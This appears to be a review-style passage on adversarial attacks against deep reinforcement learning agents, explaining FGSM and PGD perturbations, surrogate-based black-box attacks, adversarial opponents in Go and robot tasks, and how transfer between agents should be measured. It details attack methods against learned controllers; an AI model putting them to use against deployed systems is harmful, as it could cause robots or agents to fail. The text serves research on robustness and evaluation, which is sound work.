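# Adversarial transferability and performance loss in reinforcement learning agents

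## Agents, rewards and perturbed observations

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the side that misses it concedes a point. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that has learned by trial and error which moves earn reward, can play the game well from the screen image alone, but a very small change to that image can make it play badly. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) slightly perturbed one frame when the ball was close to the agent's paddle, and the agent moved down instead of up and missed the ball. When they perturbed an earlier frame, with the ball still far away, the agent lost no reward.

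Researchers call an input altered like this an adversarial example. Most early work on adversarial examples concerned image classifiers, where a wrong output is itself an error. An attack on an agent raises two questions: whether the perturbation changed the agent's action, and whether that change reduced its reward. These questions remain separate when the attacker has no access to the agent under attack (the target agent) and must compute the perturbation on another network, hoping that it will carry over, or transfer.

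### The decision process

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) write it as $(S, A, R, p, \gamma)$ in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $p(s'|s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s,a,s')$ the reward for that step, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. In Pong, the actions are paddle moves and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The first player to reach 21 points wins, so the total reward for a complete game is between −21 and +21.

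A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses: $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network with weights $\theta$ computes it. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the reward that the agent accumulates over the episode is its return, which comes in an undiscounted and a discounted form:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t, \qquad G^{\gamma} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t .$$

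Training algorithms mostly use the discounted return $G^{\gamma}$, in which later rewards count for less. Experimenters often report the undiscounted return $G$, which in an Atari game is the score. For instance, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) averages undiscounted return over ten episodes. The choice can matter because an attack that delays a reward without removing it lowers $G^{\gamma}$ but leaves $G$ unchanged.

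Two further quantities measure how well things are going partway through an episode. In the notation that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, share with most of the field, the value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ from then on:

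$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right], \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a|s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The gap between the Q-values of two actions in one state is therefore the price of taking the worse one once.

An agent rarely observes the full state. A single Pong frame, for example, does not show which way the ball is moving. Researchers working on Atari games therefore commonly give the network the last four frames together. Huang and colleagues shrink each frame to 84 by 84 pixels and scale brightness to between 0 and 1, so the input is 28,224 numbers. Much of the literature calls this stack of frames the state and writes it $s$, although "observation" would be more accurate.

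A few training algorithms recur throughout the experiments:

- A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every action and takes the action with the highest estimate.
- Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) trains a policy network with the help of a second estimate, of $V$, on many copies of the game in parallel; A2C is its synchronous version.
- Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) updates the policy from whole episodes and limits how far each update can move it.
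- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also restrains each update, with a cheaper calculation.

### What the attack changes

At each step, the environment is in a true state $s_t$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to what the agent observes, and the agent chooses an action from $\pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t + \delta_t)$. The reward and the next state depend on that action and the true $s_t$. In Pong, for example, the perturbation changes what the agent observes without moving the ball. The attack can therefore only harm the agent's performance by changing its actions.

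Zhang and colleagues call this setting the state-adversarial Markov decision process and write the attacker as a function $\nu$ that replaces $s$ with some $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The attack changes only what the agent observes, much as a faulty sensor would, and their example is a car that drives into a wall because its GPS position is wrong. They distinguish this setting from a robust Markov decision process, in which the environment itself changes (say, the mass or friction of a simulated robot) and the agent observes it accurately, and from a two-player game, in which the opponent's moves alter the real state.

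Zhang and colleagues assume that the perturbation depends only on the current state and that the rule producing it stays the same over time. Many attacks satisfy this, because the network's weights no longer change after training. Under that assumption, the attacker and the policy together act as a single new policy, $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, in the unaltered environment. This policy is usually worse than the original, but $V$ and $Q$ apply to it without modification. The loss in performance depends on how much the agent relies on its observations. They construct a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing once the attacker misreports the states. A policy that picks actions at random still collects some reward, because it ignores its observations.

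Attackers also differ in how much of the observation they can change. Huang and colleagues perturb all four frames of the network's input. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) allow changes only to the newest frame, reasoning that earlier frames are already in the agent's memory. This second attacker is weaker, but probably more plausible for most real systems.

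### Norms and budgets

An attacker with no limit could replace the whole screen, and nobody would learn much from the result. Experiments therefore set a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make, and measure the change with a norm:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i| .$$

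A bound on the L-infinity norm limits the change to any one pixel but lets the attacker change all of them. A bound on the L1 norm limits the total change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. The L2 norm falls in between. It penalises large individual changes more than L1 does but still permits them.

To compare the norms fairly, Huang and colleagues set the budgets for L∞, L2 and L1 at $\epsilon$, $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and $\epsilon d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $d = 28{,}224$, these are 0.001, about 0.17 and about 28. An L1 budget of 28 can turn 28 values from black to white, and in one of their Pong frames an L1 attack added a fake ball below the real one.

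The L-infinity attack at $\epsilon = 0.001$ makes a far subtler change, which vanishes when the image is converted back to ordinary 8-bit form. Yet in many of their tests, when the attacker had full access to the target's network, it cut the agent's return by half or more. The attacker must be able to alter the numbers just before they enter the network, because a change this small can't be made by repainting the 8-bit screen.

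A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses. Zhao and colleagues show an invisible perturbation in Pong with an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 0.62. An L-infinity budget of 0.62 would let the attacker destroy the image.

### Computing the perturbation

The most common recipe comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They start with a linear function $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight raises the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No single input has moved by more than $\epsilon$, but with thousands of inputs the sum is large. Neural networks, they argue, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same trick to work. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

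$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_s J(\theta, s, y)\right),$$

where $J$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the network's output fits the label $y$. It takes one gradient calculation. For an L2 budget, Huang and colleagues drop the sign and rescale the gradient itself to length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects course as it goes. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads

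$$s^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{B(s)}\left( s^{(k)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_s J(\theta, s^{(k)}, y)\right) \right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{B(s)}$ projects the result back into the budget if a step overshoots. For the L-infinity norm, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The search usually begins at a random point inside the budget. FGSM is PGD with a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the clean input. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. The conjecture concerns the loss $J$, and a high loss does not necessarily mean that an agent's score will be low.

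Both formulas need a label $y$. In image classification this is the image's correct class, but a Pong frame has no labelled correct action. Huang and colleagues therefore use the agent's own preferred action, $a^* = \arg\max_a \pi(a|s)$, as the label. The loss becomes $J = -\log \pi(a^*|s)$, and raising it makes the agent less likely to take that action. A DQN's policy puts all its weight on a single action, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get a usable gradient, they convert the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, $e^{Q(s,a)} / \sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}$. They use the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still plays by its original policy.

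The method assumes that the agent plays well, and it leaves reward out of the calculation. An untargeted attack of this sort steers the agent away from its preferred action without controlling which action it takes instead. The new action may lose the point or serve just as well, and for a poorly trained agent it could even be an improvement.

### What the attacker knows

Both methods also need the network's gradients. A white-box attacker can compute these directly because it has the target agent's network. A black-box attacker lacks that network, so it usually computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model of its own trained to do the same task or to imitate the target. It then applies the perturbation to the target agent's observations.

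Researchers define "black-box" differently. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), reserves the term for attackers who can do no more than query the system, and calls an attacker with partial knowledge and a surrogate grey-box. Huang and colleagues use "black-box" for two attackers who both have access to the training environment. One also knows the training algorithm and its settings and lacks only the target's random starting weights; the other doesn't know the algorithm either. Zhao and colleagues consider both of these grey-box. Their own attacker knows nothing about the agent or its training and cannot query it. It records 500 episodes of the agent at play and trains a surrogate network to predict the agent's next moves, with about 90% accuracy on average across Pong, Space Invaders and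 a simple pole-balancing task.

This is how Zhao and colleagues compare the attackers:

| Attacker | Weights | Network structure | Training algorithm | Training environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Huang and colleagues, first setting | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Huang and colleagues, second setting | no | yes | no | yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | no | no | no | no |

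The weights column matters most for transfer because it determines whether the attacker needs a surrogate. It therefore makes sense to call every attacker without the target's network black-box and to state separately what else that attacker knows. The other columns affect how closely a surrogate can resemble the target.

### From single images to whole episodes

The surprising discovery that a surrogate could work at all came from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained small networks to read handwritten digits, some on one half of the training images and some on the other. Perturbations computed to fool one network, scaled up somewhat, produced a 98% error rate in a network of a different shape trained on the same half, and 43% in a network trained on the other half. Random noise of the same magnitude produced less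 than 3%. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the others.

Those percentages are a complete account of the damage to a classifier. The test images are fixed in advance, each counts the same, and the classifier's error rate under attack is an average over separate verdicts:

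$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i + \delta_i) \neq y_i\right].$$

The corresponding figure for an agent is its expected return over an episode in which it acts on perturbed observations,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi(\cdot|s_t + \delta_t)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right],$$

and this does not break up into separate verdicts in the same way. Each action helps to determine the next state, so one changed action can spoil everything after it, or the agent can recover within a few frames. Lin and colleagues point out that the attacker also has a choice of moments, $2^L$ possible schedules in an episode of $L$ steps, and that what counts as success is the reward taken away. An attack that turns the paddle the wrong way whenever the ball arrives and one that only jiggles it between returns could change the same number of actions.

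## What it means for an attack to transfer between agents

Papers often claim that attacks transfer between agents but don't say how transfer was measured. In their survey, Wu and colleagues write that attacks designed for a DQN "maintain substantial effectiveness" against A2C and PPO agents in strategy games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on disrupting an agent through other agents in its environment, cites earlier evidence that an attack on one policy network carries over easily to another trained for the same task. It is unclear from either statement whether the second agent only acted differently, scored lower or failed completely. Researchers have measured all three, but a result on one measure can't be converted into a result on another.

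### Three measures

Suppose an attacker has $N$ observations $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and computes a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each of them on a surrogate. Write $a(s)$ for the action that the target agent takes on observing $s$. The action transfer rate is the share of observations on which the perturbation changes this action:

$$\rho_{\text{action}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a(s_i + \delta_i) \neq a(s_i)\right].$$

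An attacked observation is always compared with the clean version of the same observation. During an attacked episode, the clean version is what the agent would have observed in the state it has actually reached, not what it observed at the same time step of an unattacked episode, because the two episodes soon diverge. The source of the observations also matters, because an agent that an attack has already driven into an unfamiliar position may be easier to mislead than one in normal play.

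Return loss compares whole episodes. With $G$ for the return, as before,

$$\Delta_{\text{return}} = \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid \text{no attack}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid \text{attack}\right].$$

Huang and colleagues judge transfer by this measure, with $G$ undiscounted. The loss is negative when the perturbations happen to improve the agent's play.

The last measure needs a set $S_u$ of failure states, for instance all those in which a walking robot has fallen over. The quantity of interest is how much more often the agent ends up in one of them:

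$$\Delta_{\text{failure}} = \Pr\left[s_t \in S_u \text{ for some } t \mid \text{attack}\right] - \Pr\left[s_t \in S_u \text{ for some } t \mid \text{no attack}\right].$$

An attack on observations can reduce an agent's return or cause extra failures only by changing some of its actions, but changed actions don't guarantee either effect. Lost return and failure can also occur separately. A robot that falls on the last step of an episode has failed but lost almost no return, and one that limps through the whole episode has lost return without failing.

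### What to divide by

The action transfer rate looks like the simplest of the three, but published figures for it are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Take 1,000 perturbed observations, with these results:

| | Target's action changes | Target's action stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's action changes | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Surrogate's action stays the same | 40 | 160 | 200 |
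| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The rate is 600/1,000, or 60%, over all the inputs and 560/800, or 70%, over the inputs that fooled the surrogate. The overall rate is lower because it includes the other 200 inputs, for which the rate is 40/200, or 20%: $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

Which figure is right depends on the attacker. An attacker who perturbs every frame will change the target's action 60% of the time. An attacker who first tests each perturbation on the surrogate, and uses only those that fool it, will succeed 70% of the time but will attack only 800 times. The conditional rate is easier to misread. If a weak attack fooled the surrogate on just 10 inputs and the target on 9 of those, the rate would be 90%, even though the attack had little effect on the target. Anyone who reports the conditional rate should therefore also report how often the attack fooled the surrogate.

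Both figures can include action changes that random noise would also have caused, because an agent sometimes rates two actions almost equally, and almost any disturbance will then change which one it picks. Suppose that matched noise changes the target's action on 150 of the 1,000 observations. Noise then accounts for 15 of the 60 percentage points, leaving 45. The conditional 70% needs its own noise rate, because the 800 observations that fooled the surrogate are not a random sample. If 140 of the 150 noise-induced changes fell among them, the noise rate there would be 17.5% and the excess 52.5 points.

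### Changed actions in two early experiments

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017), an early report of transfer between agents, measured transfer by counting changed actions. Behzadan and Munir trained a DQN to play Pong with three actions (up, down, stand still). At regular intervals during training, they drew 100 observations from the agent's stored experience and computed perturbations that would make the network prefer a different, randomly chosen action. They used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which changes only the few inputs that most influence the output. They then showed the perturbed observations to a second DQN with a similar architecture, trained on the same stored experience from different random weights. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method "also affect" this second network.

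JSMA fooled the first network every time, so its transfer rate is the same whether the denominator is all perturbations or only those that fooled the first network. FGSM did not always succeed, and its success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of further training. For FGSM, it matters whether the 70% includes perturbations that had failed on the first network. The wording is also unclear about whether the second network had to choose the attacker's intended action or any different one. With 100 observations, a rate near 70% has a sampling error of about plus or minus nine percentage points. Behzadan and Munir do not report a rate for random noise.

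The paper reports a collapse in the agent's reward in a separate experiment, where the attacker perturbs the game while the target is still learning and so corrupts the policy itself. The 70% figure comes from the test-time experiment, which measured only whether the agent's action changed, not how much reward it lost.

Sharing stored experience makes the two networks about as alike as two separately initialised networks can be. Two years later, Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, gave the attacker much less. Their targets were DQN, A2C and PPO agents that balance a pole on a cart. The attacker watched 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps of a target's behaviour, trained an imitation on them, and computed FGSM perturbations against the imitation. Whenever a perturbation changed the imitation's action, they presented it to the original agent and counted a success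 if that agent's action changed too. These are the average numbers of successes per 500-step episode:

| Steps observed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175.11 | 156.44 | 173.94 |
| 2,500 | 78.19 | 151.47 | 112.96 |
| 1,000 | 3.30 | 21.58 | 74.71 |

The best result, 175 successes, amounts to 35% of the steps in an episode. Behzadan and Hsu do not report how many perturbations fooled the imitation, so the share of those that transferred is unknown. They conclude that transferability improves with more demonstrations. The counts are consistent with that, but they could also have risen because more perturbations fooled the imitation. An imitation trained on 1,000 steps might be a poor network to attack. The 3.30 successes for the DQN could come from three or four perturbations that nearly all transferred, or from 300 of which about 1% did.

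The same paper reports average losses in return of between 478 and 491 per episode, from around six to eleven perturbations, but Behzadan and Hsu assume that every perturbation works. Their attacker uses the imitation's Q-values to decide when to strike and which action to force, and the target then takes that action. The figures show that an imitation can identify the moments when a wrong move is ruinous, which is useful to an attacker, but not whether a perturbed observation would have produced that move. The DQN agent, for example, lost 486 points on average to an attacker who had watched only 1,000 steps, but in the same condition barely three real perturbations per episode changed its action.

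### Failures that carry over

For a robot or an aircraft, the changed action often matters little in itself. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) define an attack by where the system ends up. One of their test cases is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must keep its body above a height of 0.8 and its forward tilt below 1. They take a state from a safe run, shift it by at most 0.001 in L-infinity norm, and let the controller continue undisturbed. The shifted state counts as adversarial if the robot later breaks a safety limit. They find such states by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the runs tried so far and uses it to choose the next state to try. The search needs no access to the controller's network.

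This attack differs from the others in one important way. Xiong and colleagues move the robot itself, as a bump in the ground might, and the controller observes the new position correctly. They also intervene only once. What they share with the attacks on observations is the question of whether a weakness found in one policy exists in another. They call their answer the transferable ratio. If $\mathrm{Adv}(\pi_0)$ is the set of adversarial states found for controller $\pi_0$, the ratio for a second controller $\pi_1$ is

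$$\frac{\left|\{\, s \in \mathrm{Adv}(\pi_0) : \pi_1 \text{ started from } s \text{ reaches } S_u \,\}\right|}{\left|\mathrm{Adv}(\pi_0)\right|}.$$

This is a conditional rate by construction, like the 70% in the counting example.

For Hopper, the ratio depends heavily on which controller the states were found against. Of the states that made the A2C controller fail, 13% also made the PPO controller fail, while 98% of those that made PPO fail did the same to A2C. Of the states found against TRPO, 23% made PPO fail and 97% made A2C fail. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the states found against one controller made every other controller fail more than 78% of the time. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, adversarial states were generally less likely to transfer.

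The asymmetry may arise simply because A2C fails from many more states than PPO does. If each agent's set contained all of its dangerous states in some common region, the states shared by both sets would make up 13% of the A2C set and 98% of the PPO set, so the A2C set would be about 7.5 times as large. The results for random perturbations also support this explanation, though less strongly, since they made A2C fail in 1.29% of runs and PPO in 0.41%. The size estimate is rough because the search looked near each controller's own path and did not find every dangerous state.

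A PPO controller and an A2C controller have different gaits, so a robot in a mid-stride posture that only the PPO gait produces might topple as soon as A2C takes over, even without a shift of 0.001. Ruling this out would require starting A2C from the unshifted states on PPO's path and counting the failures. Xiong and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the 98% is due to the perturbation.

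Failure rates can also measure the transfer of attacks on observations. *BadWAM* (2026) examines world-action models, robot controllers that predict what will happen next as well as choosing actions, on simulated manipulation tasks, and counts an uncompleted task as a failure. One model completed 98.1% of tasks without an attack, 61.5% when the attacker computed the perturbations on the model itself, and 64.1% when the attacker computed them on a different model. The transferred attack thus lowered the completion rate by 34.0 percentage points, compared with 36.6 for the direct attack. Across all five pairings tested, transferred attacks were 2.0 to 4.7 points weaker than direct ones.

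This is a good way to present a result because it shows how often the target fails without an attack and how well an attacker with full access would do. *BadWAM* attributes the small gap to weaknesses that the models share. That may be right, but the three success rates would look much the same if any disturbance of that size made the models fail.

### Continuous actions and random choices

Pong has a handful of actions, so it is clear when two actions differ. The controllers that Xiong and colleagues attacked instead output real numbers, such as a force for each of Ant's eight motors. If a perturbation changes one of these from 0.3000 to 0.3001, the action counts as changed. The action transfer rate is therefore close to 100% for practically any attack, and also for random noise.

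The usual repair is a threshold $\kappa$. The experimenter counts an action as changed only if

$$\left\|a(s+\delta) - a(s)\right\| > \kappa .$$

For continuous actions, this needs a norm on actions as well as one on observations, and the action components need a common scale, since a steering angle and a braking force have different units. The larger difficulty is choosing the threshold $\kappa$. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that in simulated robot contests an adversary can often win by causing only small changes in the other robot's actions, so a threshold that looks sensible could miss the changes that cause harm. A large jolt to one motor for a hundredth of a second, however, may make no difference. It seems better to report the average size of the change alongside the same average for matched noise, and to measure harm by return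 loss or failure rate, both of which apply to continuous actions without modification.

Stochastic policies cause a different problem because random sampling can be mistaken for transfer. If an agent moves up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4, two actions sampled independently from the same clean observation will differ 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). An experimenter who samples one action with the perturbation and one without would therefore record a 48% action transfer rate for an attack that has no effect on the policy.

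One way out is to compare the agent's most likely actions. This throws away a lot. A perturbation that turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.51 and 0.49 leaves the most likely action in place, although the agent now does something else nearly half the time. One that turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.4 and 0.6 counts as a complete success. The total variation distance between the two distributions avoids this:

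$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|\pi(a|s+\delta) - \pi(a|s)\right| .$$

This measure is 0.48 for the perturbation that the other method does not count, 0.2 for the one that it counts in full, and zero for an attack that does nothing. For a deterministic policy, it is 1 when the action changes and 0 otherwise, so its average over observations equals the action transfer rate. Return loss has the same formula for a stochastic policy but requires more episodes, because the agent's own randomness makes its score vary more.

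### Opponents that act in the world

Some attackers enter the environment as another agent and disrupt the target through their behavior, without perturbing anything. Everything the target observes is then true, so there is no clean observation to compare it with. Moving the opponent would create a different situation, in which a different action might be correct. The action transfer rate therefore has no natural counterpart for these attacks.

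Return loss survives if one replaces "no attack" with a baseline opponent. Let $\beta$ be an opponent that the attacker trained against a surrogate agent, and $\beta_0$ an ordinary one. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{return}} = \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid \beta_0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid \beta\right].$$

An experiment in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) shows that the result now depends on the choice of $\beta_0$. A simulated robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks about on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The human can affect the robot only by being seen. The robot earns 1 for picking up each box and 2 for delivering it, for a maximum of 6 before a penalty of 0.005 per time step.

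Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO from different random seeds, alongside a human who took random steps. For each robot, they then trained three adversarial humans to minimise its return. Over 30 runs, every robot came close to the maximum return with the random human. With the adversaries, many did badly, typically because the robot froze while the human loitered near a corner. The adversaries also worked on robots they had not been trained against. One robot's mean return fell by 6.05 with a human trained against another robot, which must have left it below zero. A third robot's return fell more with that same human than with any adversary trained against it.

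Lim and Soh then retrained the robots with a more varied partner, who kept to each direction for 5 to 15 steps and so covered much more of the space. The effect disappeared, and the robots' mean returns stayed between 5.27 and 5.60 across all fifteen adversaries. This suggests that the original robots froze because they had hardly ever seen a human in that corner. If so, a human who stood there for no reason might have done as much damage as a trained adversary. The random walker was a weak baseline because it visited places the robots already knew. An untrained partner who loitered in the corner would be the nearest equivalent to matched noise.

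The best-known case of transfer between opponents comes from the board game Go. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo chooses each move by searching ahead with a neural network, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring, which KataGo does not predict. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human.

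Without further training, the same adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Because a Go game ends in a win or a loss, the win rate measures both return and failure. Given the number of games, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it plans its moves by using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's, and Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo repeatedly played different moves from those predicted.

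Whether 6.1% is a high win rate again depends on the baseline. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary loses to amateurs, so the win rate for an ordinary player of its strength must be close to zero. The baseline can be much higher against other programs. When Wang and colleagues tested some crude hand-written strategies, an earlier KataGo network playing without search lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random. Even if an adversary won every game against that network, the result would not be evidence of transfer.

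An opponent in a shared world can also lower the target's return by playing the game well rather than by misleading the target. In the box-carrying task, the road physically prevents this. Wang and colleagues check for it by looking for a cycle of wins: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary.

Later adversaries transferred much less uniformly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several defences for Go programs, including repeated retraining against new adversaries and a different type of network, the vision transformer. The table shows some of their results beside the earlier ones. The rows are only roughly comparable because the amount of search varies.

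| Adversary trained against | Win rate there | Opponent not met in training | Win rate there | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 97.3% (4,096 visits) | Leela Zero | 6.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 97.3% (4,096 visits) | ELF OpenGo | 3.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 97.3% (4,096 visits) | Vision-transformer program | 2.5% (512 visits) | Tseng and colleagues |
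| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 42% (65,536 visits) | KataGo, December 2023 | 66% (256 visits), 36% (4,096 visits) | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% (512 visits) | KataGo, 2022, and vision-transformer program | 0% (4 visits) | Tseng and colleagues |

The adversary in the last row uses a trick that doesn't involve rings of stones and did not work on any other agent. Transfer also depends on direction, as it did for Hopper. An adversary trained against the nine-round program beat the December 2023 version in 66% of games at 256 visits, while one trained against the December 2023 version won only 5% against the nine-round program. Transfer depends just as much on the choice of adversary. A second one trained against the nine-round program won just 4% of games against the December 2023 version at 256 visits.

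All these rates describe a fixed adversary, so a low rate doesn't mean that the new opponent is safe. The adversary that had won 2.5% of games against the vision-transformer program won 78% after further training against it, even with the program searching far more deeply. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy by studying the original adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. He also used it to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. All of these programs had the weakness, but the original adversary was bad at exploiting it in programs other than the one it was trained against.

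### Which claims each measure supports

An action transfer rate supports the claim that, at a given budget, a perturbation computed on one network tends to change the action another network chooses. Comparing it with the rate for matched noise can also show that the perturbation's direction matters, not just its size. Behzadan and Munir's 70% supports only the first claim, because they give no noise rate. It would be wrong to cite the figure as evidence that a black-box attacker can make an agent lose, as people sometimes do with results of this kind.

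Return loss measures how much an attack harms the target's performance on a particular task and reward. Perturbations can transfer even when return loss is near zero, because they may change hundreds of the target's actions without lowering its return. A large loss is evidence that the surrogate helped only if noise or an ordinary opponent does less harm.

Failure rates are the right basis for safety claims if someone has listed the failures that matter. The Hopper test checks only for falls, so a controller that stays upright but walks into traffic would pass. Whatever the measure, a claim that attacks transfer "between" two agents requires tests in both directions, because the same pair of controllers can yield 13% in one direction and 98% in the other.

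## How far perturbations carry over between agents, and why

A surrogate is useful to an attacker if it and the target agent's network respond similarly to small changes in input. Comparing the two networks' gradients gives a rough measure of this similarity and helps explain why the choice of surrogate matters a great deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

### Aligned gradients

Let $J_S$ be the loss that the attacker raises on the surrogate and $J_T$ the corresponding loss on the target agent. Write $g_S$ and $g_T$ for their gradients at the clean observation $s$. With an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker spends the whole budget in the direction of the surrogate's gradient:

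$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g_S}{\|g_S\|_2}.$$

Over a short enough distance the target's loss is nearly linear, so

$$J_T(s+\delta) - J_T(s) \approx g_T^\top \delta = \epsilon\,\|g_T\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Huang and colleagues use the same linear approximation to derive their white-box attacks, with one network instead of two. A white-box attacker has $g_S = g_T$ and a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. If it is negative, the perturbation backfires and makes the target more confident in its original action.

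The same formula applies to random noise. In $d$ dimensions, the average absolute cosine between a random direction and any fixed gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos\theta| = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma((d+1)/2)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} .$$

The cosine between a random direction and the target's gradient typically has an absolute value of about 0.005 for a stack of four 84 by 84 Atari frames (28,224 dimensions) and about 0.42 for Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, where the agent observes only four numbers. If a surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, it changes the target's loss about 21 times as much as a typical random direction does in Atari, but less than a quarter as much in Cartpole. Random directions lower the loss as often as they raise it, so their average effect is zero in both cases, but in Cartpole about half of them raise it substantially. A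 surrogate for an image-based agent therefore needs only a slight resemblance to the target to do better than random noise, while one for a small control task needs a close resemblance.

For an L-infinity budget, FGSM uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, and the fraction of the white-box effect that survives is

$$\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_{S,i})\, g_{T,i}}{\sum_i |g_{T,i}|}.$$

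Inputs on which the two gradients have the same sign add to the numerator, and the rest subtract from it. If the signs agree on inputs that account for 55% of the target's total gradient, the transferred attack has 10% of the white-box effect.

All of this is calculated rather than measured, and the linear approximation fails for large changes, such as an L1 attack that turns black pixels white. The approximation also describes a single step, whereas PGD takes several, and gradients that align at the clean observation may diverge at later steps. Averages over many observations can also mislead, because positive and negative cosines cancel, so the mean could be near zero even if a perturbation works strongly on half the frames.

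A higher loss is also not yet a different action. Let $z_a$ be the score that the target's network gives to action $a$, $a^*$ its preferred action and $b$ an alternative. To first order, the perturbation makes $b$ overtake $a^*$ only if

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_s (z_b - z_{a^*})\|_2 \cos\varphi > z_{a^*} - z_b ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction that closes the gap fastest. Two target agents with equally well-aligned gradients can therefore have very different action transfer rates if one of them separates its options by a wider margin.

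### Other random seeds and other algorithms

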